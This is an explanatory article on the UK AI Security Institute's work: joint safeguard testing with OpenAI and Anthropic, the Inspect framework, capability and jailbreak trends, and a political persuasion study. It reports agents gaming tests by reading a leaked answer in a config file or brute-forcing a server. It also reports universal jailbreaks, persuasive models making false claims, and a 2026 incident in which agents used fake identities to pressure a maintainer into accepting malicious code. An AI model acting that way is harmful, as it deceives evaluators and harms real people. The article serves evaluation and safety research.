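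The British institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its staff met with OpenAI's about once a week and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing its products, correcting how it enforced its rules and retraining some of the systems that detect harmful requests. By the end, the British team considered the safeguards much stronger. It could still find ways around them, but only with sophisticated methods that triggered many alerts, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they succeeded.

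Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The institutes tested the system before and after Anthropic released models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The company patched some of the weaknesses they found, and one attack led it to redesign the system's structure. Anthropic did not specify which institute found which weakness.

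Both companies provided much deeper access than the public has, including models with safeguards removed, which UK AISI had asked for in October 2024. Anthropic also let testers see its detection system's scores during testing, so they could tell how close each attempt came to succeeding. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credited this access with helping the evaluations. Without it, a real attacker would have had much more difficulty finding some of the weaknesses.

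The fixes are better evidence of the partnership's practical value than the 2024 scores, because a test that leads to a fix makes a product safer. OpenAI argued that continuing work can achieve more than a single test before a launch. But the public can check less of this work. In 2024 the institutes published their own methods and numbers, including unflattering ones, while in 2025 both referred readers to the companies' accounts. Those accounts describe weaknesses that the companies had mostly fixed and give no measure of what remained.

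The institutes have since also returned to joint scoring. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI published a preliminary assessment, done with CAISI, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had weaker cyber abilities than the leading closed American models. By then CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It had also signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Digital Watch, *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*). The White House's request that September put American reviews ahead of British tests for 17 days, which showed that UK AISI's place in the partnership still depended on political goodwill in Washington.

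## Inspect and the institute's published research

The British and American institutes also share software. Inspect is an open-source framework for testing language models, which UK AISI built for its own evaluations and released on 10 May 2024. J.J. Allaire, a member of the institute's technical staff, created it. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), Michelle Donelan said she had approved the release, and Ian Hogarth said he hoped other safety institutes, research groups and universities would build on the software.

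### How Inspect works

Without shared software, each organisation writes its own version of the same test. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that this duplicates work, leaves tests without outside review and leads testers to run fewer of them. It also makes scores hard to compare. Suppose two teams put the same 100 questions to the same model and get different scores because only one lets it reason before answering. Neither team can tell why without seeing the other's code. Tests of agents are even harder to repeat, because each team must also build the computer system in which the agent works. UK AISI later released an extension, Inspect Cyber, to standardise that part of hacking tests.

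A test in UK AISI's *Inspect* has three main components. The dataset is a table of inputs, usually questions, and targets, which are correct answers or grading instructions. The solver is the procedure that produces an answer. The simplest solver sends the model the question and collects the reply, while others tell the model to reason step by step or to criticise its first attempt. The scorer compares the answer with the target, either by matching text or by having another model grade it. Inspect also logs the whole run.

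A small test might have four questions:

| Input | Target | Model's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the chemical symbol for sodium? | Na | Na | 1 |
| How many bits are in a byte? | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Which port do secure websites normally use? | 443 | 443 | 1 |
| What is 17 × 23? | 391 | 381 | 0 |

The solver puts each question to the model, the scorer marks three answers right, and the score is 75%. Anyone who reads the log can see that the model got the multiplication wrong, rather than having a correct answer rejected for its formatting. To test another company's model, the tester changes only the model's name in the command.

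The same structure works for agents. In a capture-the-flag challenge like those in the joint tests, the instruction is the input and the hidden string is the target. The tester replaces the simple solver with an agent that uses tools inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The scorer then checks the string the agent submits. The log contains every command, so a tester can see how far a failed attempt got. People can also attempt the task through Inspect, which provides a human score for comparison.

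A sandbox protects the tester's machines, but it doesn't necessarily keep the agent off the internet. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* notes that Inspect supports sandboxes with no internet connection, but the tester has to choose one. According to UK AISI's *Cybench*, a guide to one set of hacking challenges, users can pick a sandbox that filters which sites the agent reaches or one with unrestricted access, which requires them to first change a setting to acknowledge the risk.

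### Use by other testers

In November 2024 the institute added Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests built with the London organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. The tests cover subjects such as coding, mathematics, cyber-security and safeguards, and a user can run any of them on any model with a single command. UK AISI reported in 2026 that the collection had grown from dozens of tests to more than 200, and that more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect itself.

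The best evidence of Inspect's value is that other testers have given up their own tools for it. METR had built a rival tool called Vivaria. METR's *Vivaria* announced that the group was moving its internal work to Inspect and recommended that new projects do the same. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, dropped its in-house framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing features that would have taken it months to build. CAISI, the US institute, also runs its evaluations on Inspect, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). These evaluations include Cybench, whose 40 challenges come from past hacking competitions.

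A new testing team that uses Inspect still needs computers to run large models, a safe place to run untrusted code, and a way to track spending on calls to the companies' models. In 2026 the institute published its own methods for meeting these needs as the Engineering Playbook, with code where it could release it. Allaire has founded a company, Meridian Labs, which now develops Inspect jointly with the institute.

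### Keeping shared tests reliable

In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) described their first eight months maintaining Inspect Evals for Arcadia Impact. Volunteers rebuild a test from the paper that introduced it, then run it on leading models to see whether the result is within 5% of the published one. It often isn't, because many papers omit details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A full run can also cost too much, so volunteers often check only 10–20% of a test's questions, or as many as they can run for $100. This makes the comparison noisier, and they may miss rare faults. They have to repeat the manual checks each time someone updates a test.

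A model can also give different answers to the same question, so a single run may be misleading. To decide how many runs are enough, Abbas and her co-authors put 100 questions to a model ten times each. They compare E[σ²], the average variance among repeated answers to the same question, with Var(x̄), the variance between the questions' average scores. They look for a number of runs, K, that makes E[σ²]/K much smaller than Var(x̄). If E[σ²] is 0.10 and Var(x̄) is 0.15, for example, a single run is too noisy. Five runs cut E[σ²]/K to 0.02, and further runs add little. Repetition can't make up for having too few questions, as in the four-question test above, which has a standard error of 25 percentage points.

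Abbas and colleagues warned that an error in a popular test could affect everyone who uses it, and that relying on one collection could lead the field to neglect abilities the collection does not cover. For consistency, they did not tailor prompts to each model. That suits comparisons between models better than safety tests, which are meant to find the most a model can do. The institute paid for the collection's development and maintenance, but Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* later asked donors for $50,000 to keep it going while the project found a wider range of funders.

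Inspect can work as designed and still produce a wrong score if the task is badly chosen. CAISI found that agents had solved one Cybench challenge by reading the answer, which someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 also found solutions to a few challenges online. In another test, a model was supposed to exploit a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data until it was overwhelmed, and the scorer recorded a success. CAISI used Inspect to help detect cheating by having AI models search the saved transcripts, and people then checked the successful cases.

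### The first published results

Ten days after releasing Inspect, the institute published its first technical results, from tests it had run with the software. It examined five models that were already in public use and identified them only by colours (UK AISI, 2024).

In chemistry and biology, the models answered more than 600 private questions that experts had written. People with doctorates or relevant work experience answered questions from the same set, with web search and up to an hour for each. Most models did about as well as these experts, but the comparison was limited because only two experts answered each basic biology question. The automated grader seldom passed an answer that human graders had judged wrong, but it agreed with them less often about which answers were partly right.

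The models did much worse when they had to act:

- **Cyber-attacks.** The best models solved more than half of 83 public challenges for high-school students, with three attempts at each. On 12 challenges for university students, they managed only some problems that involved working out how a program functions. They did about as well on ten private challenges as on the public ones, so they had probably not just memorised the answers.
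- **Agent tasks.** Two models completed 20–40% of tasks that would take a software engineer less than an hour. None completed a longer task, which could take a person from four to 20 hours. The models made good plans but didn't test their work enough or correct early mistakes.

The institute tested the safeguards of four of the models. Without any jailbreak, one model answered 28% of a private set of harmful questions. With simple jailbreaks, all four answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The testers also applied the jailbreaks to harmless questions on similar subjects and found little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the harmful answers could be correct too.

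### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 the institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends, which draws on tests of more than 30 models. For the previous two years it had shared its results mainly within government and with companies. Leung is one of more than 60 contributors, who are listed without their individual roles.

| Measure | Earlier result | 2025 result |
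|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks solved | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Software tasks of over an hour solved | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Length of cyber task a model can finish half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Simplified self-replication tasks solved | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

Task length is an estimate of how long a human expert would need. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled about every eight months. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time, one that would normally require more than ten years' experience.

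The 50% score on apprentice-level tasks is more impressive than it looks beside the 2024 joint test results, because it is an average over single attempts, whereas the joint tests counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. But the tasks may be easier than "apprentice-level" implies, because the Trends Report equates that level with less than a year's experience, while the joint reports specified one to three years.

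The scores also depend on the tools the testers give a model. The institute's staff spent two weeks improving one agent's instructions and tools, which raised its success rate on practice cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Models still struggled in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps. They also did worse at the later stages of self-replication than at the early ones, such as obtaining money and computing power.

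In biology, the institute had begun to measure how much models help people. Non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. This is better evidence about misuse than a model's exam score, although writing a plan is easier than carrying it out.

According to the report, the institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to create one rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The later model can still be broken, but fewer people have the skill and patience to do it, and the company has more time to notice those who try.

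The 40-fold rise comes from comparing just two unnamed models, and it covers only requests about biological misuse, which companies guard most heavily. Part of the gap exists because a publicly known attack still worked on the older model, while the newer one required a new attack. Progress was much weaker elsewhere. One model took five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but only 10 minutes for another kind of request. A model with publicly available weights took 20 minutes. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and UK AISI concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

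### The persuasion study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) came out of the institute's research on human influence and was published in *Science* on 4 December 2025. Christopher Summerfield, one of the institute's research directors, was a senior author; Leung was not an author. The study consisted of three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues.

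Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Across the conditions tested, the conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points relative to the control group. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the original effect remained.

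Giving the models personal information added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring arguments to each person. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy the researchers tried. Additional training also made models more persuasive. In one method, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of the much larger GPT-4o. People with little money or computing power may therefore be able to produce persuasive AI.

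The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. When they told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive, so the false claims may not have been what persuaded people. It's more likely that models persuade by making many claims, and make more mistakes as they do so.

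AISI summarised this study too loosely in the Trends Report. It said persuasiveness increases with size among the companies' own models, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link for that group. It also listed size as a factor reducing accuracy, although larger models were more accurate when the researchers gave every model the same additional training.

The effect on real politics may be smaller than in the experiments, where the participants were paid. In *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) noted that people may be unwilling to have long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot. In a separate experiment, the institute found that people who researched political issues with AI learned roughly as much as those who used an internet search, and were no more likely to believe misinformation.

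### Changes in 2026

Some of the 2025 findings were soon out of date. In 2026 UK AISI reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. Models had struggled with such tests a few months earlier. In March UK AISI reported that models solved more cyber tasks when testers gave them a larger computing budget, so earlier scores may have been low partly because the agents ran out of budget.

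In July 2026, while Leung was still chief technology officer, agents in one of the institute's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, attributed the behaviour to the agents' persistence and to the institute's own choices, including open internet access, disabled safety filters, faulty instructions in some runs and a lack of live monitoring.
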